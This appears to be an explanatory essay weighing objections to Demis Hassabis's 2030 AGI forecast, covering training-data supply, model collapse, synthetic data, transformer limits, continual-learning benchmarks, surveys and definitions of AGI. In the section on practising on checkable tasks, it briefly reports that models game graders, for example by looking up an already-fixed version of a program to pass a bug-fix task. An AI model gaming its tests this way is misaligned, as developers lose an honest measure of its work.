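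The predictions closest to AGI have this form too. As of August 2026, his list had an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030. He means a system for which no day repeats another, whereas he says every day is the same for current systems. A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. One that understands its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does, would not come in his lifetime, which he counts as ending in 2050.

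These dates commit Brooks to much less than 300 years, since AGI in 2060 would contradict none of them. They still conflict with Hassabis's forecast, which puts AGI 18 years before Brooks's robot dog. The mouse prediction is the only one of the three that could be proved wrong before 2030, if someone builds a system that carries its experience from one day to the next as a mouse does. Brooks, who will grade the prediction himself, has not said how he would test for that.

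## The objection that training data is running out

Srinivas Padmanabhuni told NDTV in May 2026 that he doubted Hassabis's date partly because the volume of original training data was "shrinking due to infusion of large generated data". Musk had made a stronger claim in January 2025, in an interview streamed on X with Mark Penn, who runs the marketing company Stagwell. He said that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

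Musk thinks developers have used up the limited supply of human writing. Padmanabhuni's claim is mainly about AI-written text mixing with the rest. Taken literally, his claim is wrong, because adding AI-written pages doesn't remove human-written ones. The human share of the web is shrinking, but people are still writing, and archives hold copies of the web from before 2022. His claim needs the further premise that training on generated text makes models worse.

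### How much text there is

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made the best-known estimate of the supply of training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) first predicted that good text would run out by 2024, and a June 2024 revision moved the date to 2028.

The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds

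250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raises the median to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is repetitive or badly written, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. But developers can train a model on the same text several times and still improve it, which the researchers counted as increasing the supply up to fivefold. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

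The largest known training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continues, the time until a single training run uses the whole stock is

years = ln(stock / current size) / ln(yearly growth)

For a stock of 300 trillion tokens and a current size of 15 trillion, that is ln 20 / ln 2.4, or 3.4 years. The table starts from 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024. Its last column uses the faster growth rate from a later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

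| Effective stock | Used up, at 2.4-fold growth | Used up, at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | Late 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2028 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date it runs out by less than three years, because training sets grow so fast. The estimate's history shows this. In 2022 the researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from books, papers and other curated sources. They then learned that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, and that repeating data did little harm. Their estimate of the stock grew thirtyfold, but the date moved by only four years.

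Their full projection is less definite than the table, giving an 80% chance that the text runs out between 2026 and 2032. The later years allow for slower growth in computing power. The date also depends on how developers design their models. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less, so many developers use more text than they need. Doing this moderately brings the date forward to 2027, and doing it to an extreme, to 2025.

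Musk's date of 2024 matches the forecast that Epoch had already withdrawn. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists training sets of about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.3, 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek V3 and up to 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The largest is only 9% to 35% of the usable text in Epoch's median estimate, before any repetition. Some companies keep their figures secret and may have used more. Nairametrics (2025) quotes Musk as saying that developers had "literally run out of the entire internet", all books and all interesting videos, which goes further than the reasonable claim that they had used the best and most accessible text. It adds that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had said a month earlier that the industry had reached "peak data".

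### What happens when the text runs out

Models could keep improving after developers had used all the available text. Developers could enlarge the models without adding training data, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could bring gains equivalent to increasing computing power a hundredfold in the usual way. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, so that is about three years of ordinary progress. If the text ran out in 2028, models could in principle still reach the level that ordinary scaling would have reached in 2031, a year after the 2030 date Hassabis named in May. But the gains would slow as models neared the limit of this approach, and larger models would cost more to run.

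More human text would help only a little. Private messages and closed social networks could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would violate the writers' privacy. Paying people to write is even less promising, because ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Some website owners are also restricting the use of their existing text. Rogelberg cites a study of 14,000 web domains which found that some of the sources behind AI training sets had restricted their use by as much as 45%.

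Images and video are a larger reserve, and LeCun's comparison of a child's sensory data with an LLM's text is an argument for using them. Epoch's estimates of this reserve differ. In 2024 its researchers estimated that all images and video were equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens of text and concluded that this was too little to prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030* suggests that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough to last until 2030. Whether a model learns to reason better from a million hours of video probably matters more than this difference, and neither estimate measures that.

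Researchers also disagree about whether data is the main constraint. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says that computing power is no longer the main constraint, and presents a system that generates new training text from a limited supply of human-written text. Hassabis had called computing power the biggest bottleneck in April. He had better access to a leading laboratory's accounts, and the paper's method would matter only if data were short.

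### How rare things disappear

The argument that training on generated text damages models rests on an effect called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output becomes so uniform that it barely resembles that data.

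A small example shows why the rare parts disappear first. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences at random. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the disease, so the chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new sentences cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model after it. If at least one sentence mentions the disease, it survives that round but could still disappear in the next.

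| Sentences that mention the topic at the start | Chance it has vanished after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The models in this example make no mistakes, so the loss comes entirely from drawing a limited sample. Shumailov and colleagues describe two more sources of error: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model. All three errors can build up over generations of models.

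They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each passage of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64 and trained the next model on the output. When the training data included none of the original text, later models scored 20 to 28 points worse than the first model's 34 on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about architecture, but by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

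The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers generated text by searching for very likely continuations, which tends to discard rare phrases before the next model trains. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor.

### Keeping the human text

Developers can keep their old data when they train a new LLM. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replying to an early version of the collapse research. They trained successive language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. After each generation, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. The models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier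 ones, including the originals.

In another version, they increased the amount of generated text just as fast but left out the originals. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set was not the explanation.

They also worked through the mathematics for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship. If every generation replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, because its mistakes are diluted by everything that came before. The total is then

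1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. With growing amounts of purely generated data, generation i adds 1/i, and that total has no limit.

| Use of data | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with a growing amount of generated data | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Add generated data to the old data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

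(The unit is the error added by the first generation.)

The reply has weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment never compared human writing with generated writing. In a test with images of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. But the basic argument holds for the rare disease too, because a developer who keeps the first 1,000 sentences also keeps the one that mentions it.

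By 2026 the dispute had narrowed to the effect of training on a mixture of human and generated text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when generated data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. *Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic and cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. *Position* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether data accumulates and how much of it remains human-written.

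The two percentages can both be right, because a model can stop improving as it trains on more text without collapsing. A standstill would still count against a forecast based on continued growth. The more relevant limitation is that most of these proofs assume developers train on generated text without selecting it, whereas in practice they filter it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies training on filtered text and finds that the benefit depends on how biased the checker is and how strictly it selects. A biased checker can pass on its own errors, so filtering helps only as far as the checker can tell good text from bad.

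### How much of the web is generated

The web contains much more AI-generated text than it did when these experiments began. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

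The share is much higher among new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI has been the main writer of about half of new English-language articles since early 2025, according to the company Graphite. This is compatible with the 24% figure because most pages in the archive are not new articles. Both figures support Padmanabhuni's observation that generated material is flooding in.

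Developers can also avoid AI text more easily than one would expect from either figure. On the websites that other important sites link to most, only 11.6% of pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses. Developers can favour well-connected sites and old archives. Some of the 24% is also human writing that AI has edited, which still contains what a person knew. But this selection reduces the supply of new human text, so the two forms of the objection reinforce each other a little.

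### Text generated on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately. In October 2025, a team mostly at Meta tested this method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). They used a model to rewrite web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write new "textbooks" from keywords and outlines. They trained more than 1,000 LLMs of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, then compared how well these LLMs predicted ordinary human text.

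| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same accuracy five to ten times as fast, with larger amounts of data |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |

The mixture did better than either kind of text alone, which is evidence against the idea that any generated text spoils a training set. It worked best when about 30% of the pages were rewritten. If a fivefold to tenfold gain held for the largest models, it would delay the shortage by roughly two to two and a half years, according to the formula above.

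That is probably too generous. Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which Epoch's estimate already allows for. Larger models also tolerated less synthetic text. The experiment covered only one generation, whereas collapse builds up over several. Rewriting gets more use out of existing human knowledge but doesn't add to it, and the textbooks, which relied more on what the model had already learned, showed signs of the damage that the theory predicts.

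### Practising on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can add information that a model doesn't already have. Musk compared synthetic data to a model that writes an essay and then grades it. Running a program that the model wrote is a better check, because whether the program works doesn't depend on the model's own assessment.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business, describe the process. Each task has a prompt and a grader, and is set in an environment where the model can act. The environment might be a codebase with a bug, a copy of a booking website or a simulated spreadsheet. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful strategies more likely.

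The tasks have to be difficult but possible. The model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Developers therefore want a range of difficulty, so that learning the easier tasks helps the model solve the harder ones. They may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

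This training needs very little human text. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempts. That is at least tens of thousands of generated tokens for every human one. Earlier, Google DeepMind trained its geometry system AlphaGeometry on 100 million synthetic examples. Both cases differ from the collapse experiments, in which each model is trained on its predecessor's output whether it is right or wrong.

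It is less certain that practice teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. *AI in 2030* mentions early evidence that LLMs generate data only within the range of what they have learned. If so, reinforcement learning would mostly make existing abilities more reliable. But AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which counts against a strict version of this view, since nobody had written down the solutions for it to learn.

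The supply of tasks has limits too. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and a convincing copy of a complex office program can cost about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those task prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Quality is a bigger problem than money, because models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program in which someone has already fixed it. Developers now have to worry about a shortage of people who can write good tests.

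Developers began with mathematics and code, but office work is now the main area of growth. Much of it can be checked, for example by comparing a pivot table with the correct one. But even in programming, a clumsy solution can pass a test as easily as an elegant one. Essays and business strategies are often graded by another LLM with a list of criteria, which recalls Musk's description of AI marking its own work. Slow results are another obstacle, since nobody can run a five-year drug trial 64 times to see which attempt works.

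### What the shortage does to a 2030 date

An Epoch AI report concludes that human text might run out by 2030 but that data in general won't. Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, commissioned the report, and the conclusion suits his forecast. But the same researchers had said in a 2024 paper that they expected developers to overcome the shortage, and their estimates of the text supply don't particularly favor his forecast.

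Padmanabhuni's argument therefore does little to rule out AI that excels at mathematics, programming and other checkable work by 2030, but it counts more against a forecast of AI that matches people at everything. Human text covers nearly every subject, while checkable tasks cover only some, so relying more on those tasks for training should make progress more uneven. METR's tests in November 2026 fit this, since the best models could finish a week's programming but could not design a useful evaluation. How much later AGI would come depends on whether skill gained from checkable tasks carries over to other work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well as others, which is discouraging but only anecdotal.

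It is odd to cite Musk in support of a late date, because he predicted AGI in 2026 eleven months after saying that human knowledge was exhausted. The two statements are consistent if he thinks synthetic data can fill the gap. He called it the only way to supplement human data, though he also warned that it makes hallucinations more likely. Either human data ran out in 2024, as he said, and the whole advance from GPT-5's two-hour tasks to the week-long tasks of November 2026 came afterward, or he was wrong and developers still had human text in reserve.

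## The objection that transformers are not enough

Padmanabhuni also objected to the design of current models. He told NDTV that "purely" transformer models can't demonstrate some kinds of realistic human behaviour, and that developers "need activity models" for these. NDTV says activity models understand and predict what people do, from walking or running to more complex daily activities.

Such a model might use a phone's motion sensor to detect that the phone's owner is climbing stairs, or a kitchen camera to predict that someone holding an empty kettle will go to the tap. An activity model can also be a transformer, since the first term describes what a system does and the second describes its design. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from video and is built from transformers.

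Taken literally, the objection barely affects Hassabis's date. His AGI has to match people's cognitive abilities, which include guessing what others will do next, but it doesn't have to walk as they do. Activity models might not be enough to produce realistic behaviour either. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues in *Future of AI Research* that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video, because it learns which events tend to occur together without being able to test which ones cause others. An activity model that learned only from recordings would have much the same weakness as an LLM that learned only from text.

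The word "purely" points to a more serious objection, that AGI needs something a transformer can't supply. Critics complain that long inputs require a lot of computation, that a model can take in only so much at once, and that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed afterwards, so it learns nothing lasting from experience. Engineers have fairly good ways around the first two problems, but lasting learning is much harder to achieve.

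### Long inputs

When a transformer processes text, it compares each token with all the earlier ones. For each token i, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The token's new representation is an average of the values, in which some tokens count for more than others:

output_i = Σ_j s_ij v_j, with s_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here j runs over the token itself and every earlier token, d is the length of each query and key, and the shares s_ij add up to one. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large share, so the word "it" can take its meaning from a noun three pages back.

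Comparing every token in a text of n tokens with itself and all earlier tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons each time the network does it. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to the length, so the comparisons make up most of the computation only for long texts.

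Engineers reduce the computation by having most layers compare each token only with recent ones, or by replacing the comparisons in some layers with a running summary of fixed size. Updating the summary takes the same work for every token, however long the text, but the summary has to drop details that a full comparison could have found. Some developers therefore combine these summaries with full comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open model from September 2025, uses running summaries in three of every four layers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models differ from the plain transformer. But if transformers became too expensive, developers would already have a partial replacement.

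The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, has grown from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to about a million for several leading models. At the reading speed in LeCun's Brown slides, a million tokens is about five days of reading. That is enough for most single tasks but far less than an employee picks up in a year. Agents partly compensate by summarising older parts of their work, or by saving notes in files and searching them later.

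A transformer also does roughly the same amount of calculation per token whether a question is easy or hard. Developers get around this by training models to write out their reasoning, since every extra token means another pass through the network. Tools help when an answer must be exact. Brodsky reports in *Beyond big models* that Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, complained that models able to solve olympiad problems still fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. Rossi's employer, IBM, is working on systems in which a language model proposes an answer and a rule-based program checks its logic. An agent that uses a calculator or runs its own code already works partly like this, so it isn't purely a transformer in Padmanabhuni's sense.

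### Why the weights stay fixed

When a user corrects an LLM, the correction goes into the context, but the weights stay the same. Unless the system saves a note or the developer later trains on the conversation, the correction won't be available in the next conversation.

The transformer design doesn't require developers to freeze a model's weights after training, and they can resume training whenever they like. They freeze other kinds of network too, so replacing transformers with a different design wouldn't by itself produce a system that keeps learning.

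One reason to leave a model's weights unchanged is forgetting. The same weights serve all of its skills, so training it on one company's accounts could make it worse at chemistry. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is losing its certification, and that computing time matters less. After its release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, customers' tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights and no longer count if those weights change.

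The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file. Of the eight steps in its argument, one has a proof, six rest on measurements and the last is still open. A laboratory that solved forgetting would still have to work out how to test a model that changes every week. The testing problem could delay the release of a continually learning system more than its invention, and Hassabis's forecast is about when AGI will exist.

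### How much agents learn from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent measurement of whether agents get better at a job as they do more of it. (ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning, but within a single environment.) The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing strategy games. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers that the column "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified doesn't need to run queries to find out again. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

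A strong model could score well on such a task without learning anything. The researchers therefore run each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every question, and calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose an agent that always starts afresh uses an average of 12 of its 15 queries, saving 20%. An agent that learns from experience and averages nine queries saves 40%. Since the maximum score is 100%, the gain from experience is 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 25%.

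No system did much better than that. The highest average gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The other models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which is more expensive than Sonnet. Systems built specially for memory did worse. Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. A system called ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. Agents often kept early assumptions after feedback had shown them to be wrong, or relied too heavily on the latest examples.

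A perfect score may be impossible, because an agent has to explore the database before it knows anything about it. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that for many of the tasks nobody has defined the best way to learn. Stronger models have also come out since. The ranking is more worrying than the 25% figure, because notes and playbooks are the usual remedy for a limited context window, and they did worse than keeping everything in the window, which stops working once it is full.

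All of these systems store what they learn as text, and none of the frontier models in the test changed its weights as it worked. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares storing lessons as text with updating the weights. It finds that methods that rewrite the prompt adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning that continues during use is best at taking in changed facts, but it is sensitive to errors in the reward. The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single ability, which makes it less likely that one breakthrough will supply all of it.

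Remembering more can also have a drawback. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that agents that keep their experience spend less time re-exploring the same things, but sometimes skip checks that the current task needs. It suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could teach them to use their experience better. If so, the improvement would probably come first in the fields where AI is already strongest.

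AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* is more optimistic. It scored models on ten equally weighted abilities and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. It named visual processing and continual learning as the largest gaps and described both as tractable. But GPT-5's improvement came mainly from images, audio, mathematics and a larger context window, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence of how fast continual learning will improve.

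### What researchers said about scaling

Sceptics of short timelines often cite a survey that the AAAI published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that AGI would come from "scaling up current AI approaches". Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view of LLMs.

The survey had 475 respondents from the AAAI community. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Just over half were in North America. A separate panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Rodney Brooks, wrote the report.

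The 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered them. AAAI warns that self-selection may have biased the answers on embodied AI.

The question is about scaling alone and mentions no date. A respondent could expect scaling to fail, researchers to find the missing idea in 2027 and AGI to arrive in 2029. Brodsky's article also overstates the result by reporting that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough. Someone who answered "very unlikely" could have expected AGI to come from a new kind of neural network, which would still be deep learning.

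It is also unclear what counts as a "current" approach. In early 2025, developers had only just begun to train models at length on written-out reasoning, and few agents could work for more than an hour. Respondents who saw this training as new could accept all the progress since then without changing their answer, while those who counted it as scaling have more reason to reconsider. On reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 make that figure look too high, even though some systems use symbolic programs to check their proofs.

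O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) published a much larger survey a year later, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, with 4,260 responses. But they collected the responses in June and July 2024, before the AAAI's report came out. They avoided asking for predictions because they think predictions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that did ask for dates, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, just before Hassabis's keynote. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, which makes 2030 look very early. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting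 contests, gave a median of 2047.

That is better evidence against Hassabis's date than the AAAI's 76%, but the same experts underestimated progress in software. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was that the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at three hours and six minutes. The experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. METR's November figure of about a working week at 50% reliability corresponds to about ten hours at 80%, if β is 1 in METR's formula. Models may therefore have reached eight hours about four years early. The experts could still be right about AGI, since their definition covers nearly all non-physical work, but their dates probably rely partly on expectations that are already out of date.

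### The breakthroughs Hassabis expects

Hassabis would probably have answered the AAAI's question as the majority did, since he thought in January that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. Kahn reports that at Davos Hassabis listed continuous learning and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning among what AI still lacked. He also wanted AI to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he called "much harder" than tackling existing ones.

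Vinyals, his colleague on Gemini, described a similar gap in May. He said that if he had seen today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. They were strong at code and mathematics, and their reasoning was becoming more general, but they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder. AI has since come much closer to breakthroughs in mathematics, at least, but the tests of continual learning show no comparable improvement.

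Padmanabhuni and Hassabis therefore agree that something may be missing but disagree about how soon someone will supply it. Hassabis isn't certain that a gap exists. In an interview that Versolexis had transcribed by April 2026, he said he would back Google and DeepMind to make the next breakthroughs "if there are any missing ones", because by his count they had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. This is a better argument about who will make the next breakthrough than about when. In the conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said the leading laboratories could see "what extra things are needed" and were working on them.

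His other remarks imply that the missing pieces are large. The AI Corner, a newsletter, summarised an interview with him after he became DeepMind's chair in August. According to the newsletter, he thought scale alone might never be enough and still expected one or two breakthroughs comparable to the transformer or the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who was on stage with him, rejected the timeline.

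In October he shortened his forecast to two to three years, but it is unclear whether he still expected such a breakthrough. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) says that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome, which could include a missing breakthrough. 澎湃新闻 quotes him as seeing hard things ahead but no insurmountable obstacles, though the remark follows a passage about AI's benefits for health and may not refer to AGI. He may have dropped the condition, or he may expect researchers to meet it very soon.

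The transformer took five years to get from a research paper in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022. At that pace, a comparable invention made in 2027 would lead to a famous product in 2032, later than any date Hassabis has recently given. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, argues in reply that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that laboratories now have the computing power to train a new design at full size almost at once. The reply is plausible for a design that runs well on existing chips.

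The post also estimates how long the next big idea will take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of still waiting after another s years is

P(still waiting) = t / (t + s)

Nine years after the transformer, this formula gives a 50% chance of a comparable breakthrough within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. AGI could therefore require a new idea and still not be decades away. But the formula gives only about a one-in-three chance of a transformer-sized breakthrough by the end of 2030, which is lower than the 50% that Hassabis gives AGI itself, even if one breakthrough would be enough for AGI.

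The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. In 1989, researchers described how neural networks forget old skills as they learn new ones. If we count from then, the rule gives only about an 11% chance of a solution by the end of 2030. Neither figure accounts for the huge growth in the number of people working on AI, or for the help they now get from it, so both are probably too low.

The size of the missing advance matters more than the choice of formula. The post's landmarks also include training chatbots on human feedback, in 2022, and written-out reasoning, only two years later in 2024. If lasting learning needs an advance of that size, AGI by 2030 remains plausible even though today's models learn little from experience. Hassabis's comparison with the transformer suggests that he expects something bigger, which makes his date harder to defend.

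## What each forecast means by AGI, and how far apart the dates are

Whether AGI still needs a breakthrough depends on how AGI is defined, and by autumn 2026 some people in the industry were saying it had already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that humanity had entered the AGI era. Three days later a podcaster asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how many years away AGI was, and Huang said he thought it was here. He added that the chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves was still zero. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) lists both remarks alongside Hassabis's October forecast that AGI was two to three years away. All three men knew the same generation of systems, so they probably meant different things by AGI.

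A forecast that leaves AGI undefined is hard to grade. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes the annual State of AI Report and grades his own predictions a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the last of Benaich's nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich is fairly strict, grading two of his previous year's predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so next autumn he could follow Brockman and mark it right or follow Hassabis and mark it wrong.

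### What the four men mean

For Hassabis, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities and have them consistently. In February 2026 The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, reported his complaint that current systems are impressive but uneven and sometimes fail at simple mathematics. A high average would not meet his standard, because a system could outperform people across a hundred tasks overall and still fail at ten that any adult can do. The newspaper's headline attributes to him the claim that AGI must surpass human intelligence, but his definition only requires AI to match it.

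Even so, matching it is a demanding standard. At Davos he included the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which no single person has. According to 程, he also dismisses high scores on standard benchmarks as the result of tuning for narrow tasks, and thinks original thought matters most.

Musk's 2024 forecast was about when AI would be smarter than the smartest human, but "smarter" has no standard measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed, and few people would object. But a defender could cite the mathematics that AI did in 2026 to argue that Musk was only a few months out, and his wording is too vague to settle the disagreement. His newer phrase, superhuman at "anything digital", is easier to test.

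Brooks defined AGI to Om Malik as a machine that can do everything people do with their brains. Taken literally, this is broader than Hassabis's definition, because brains also control hands. Brooks expects robots to improve slowly, so the broader definition could explain decades of the gap between their dates, but not nearly 300 years.

LeCun rejects the phrase "general intelligence" but accepts "human-level AI". The Decoder reported that, on the podcast where he attacked the phrase, he described intelligence as working out what to represent about reality in order to predict it, then using the predictions to plan. By that standard, a system could know a great deal and still fall short if it couldn't predict the effects of its own actions.

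### The Einstein Test

Hassabis also proposed a test for AGI in February. The Asia Business Daily quotes him as wanting to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein arrived at in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. The quotations may have been translated into Korean and back, but the years are clear, and Kanchwala gives the same two. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the proposal to an interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February.

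程 also dates the proposal to February but describes a different test, in which the cut-off is 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Hassabis may have used both versions on different occasions, since he has also asked, without naming a year, whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. His quoted words for the February proposal support the version with a 1911 cut-off and general relativity.

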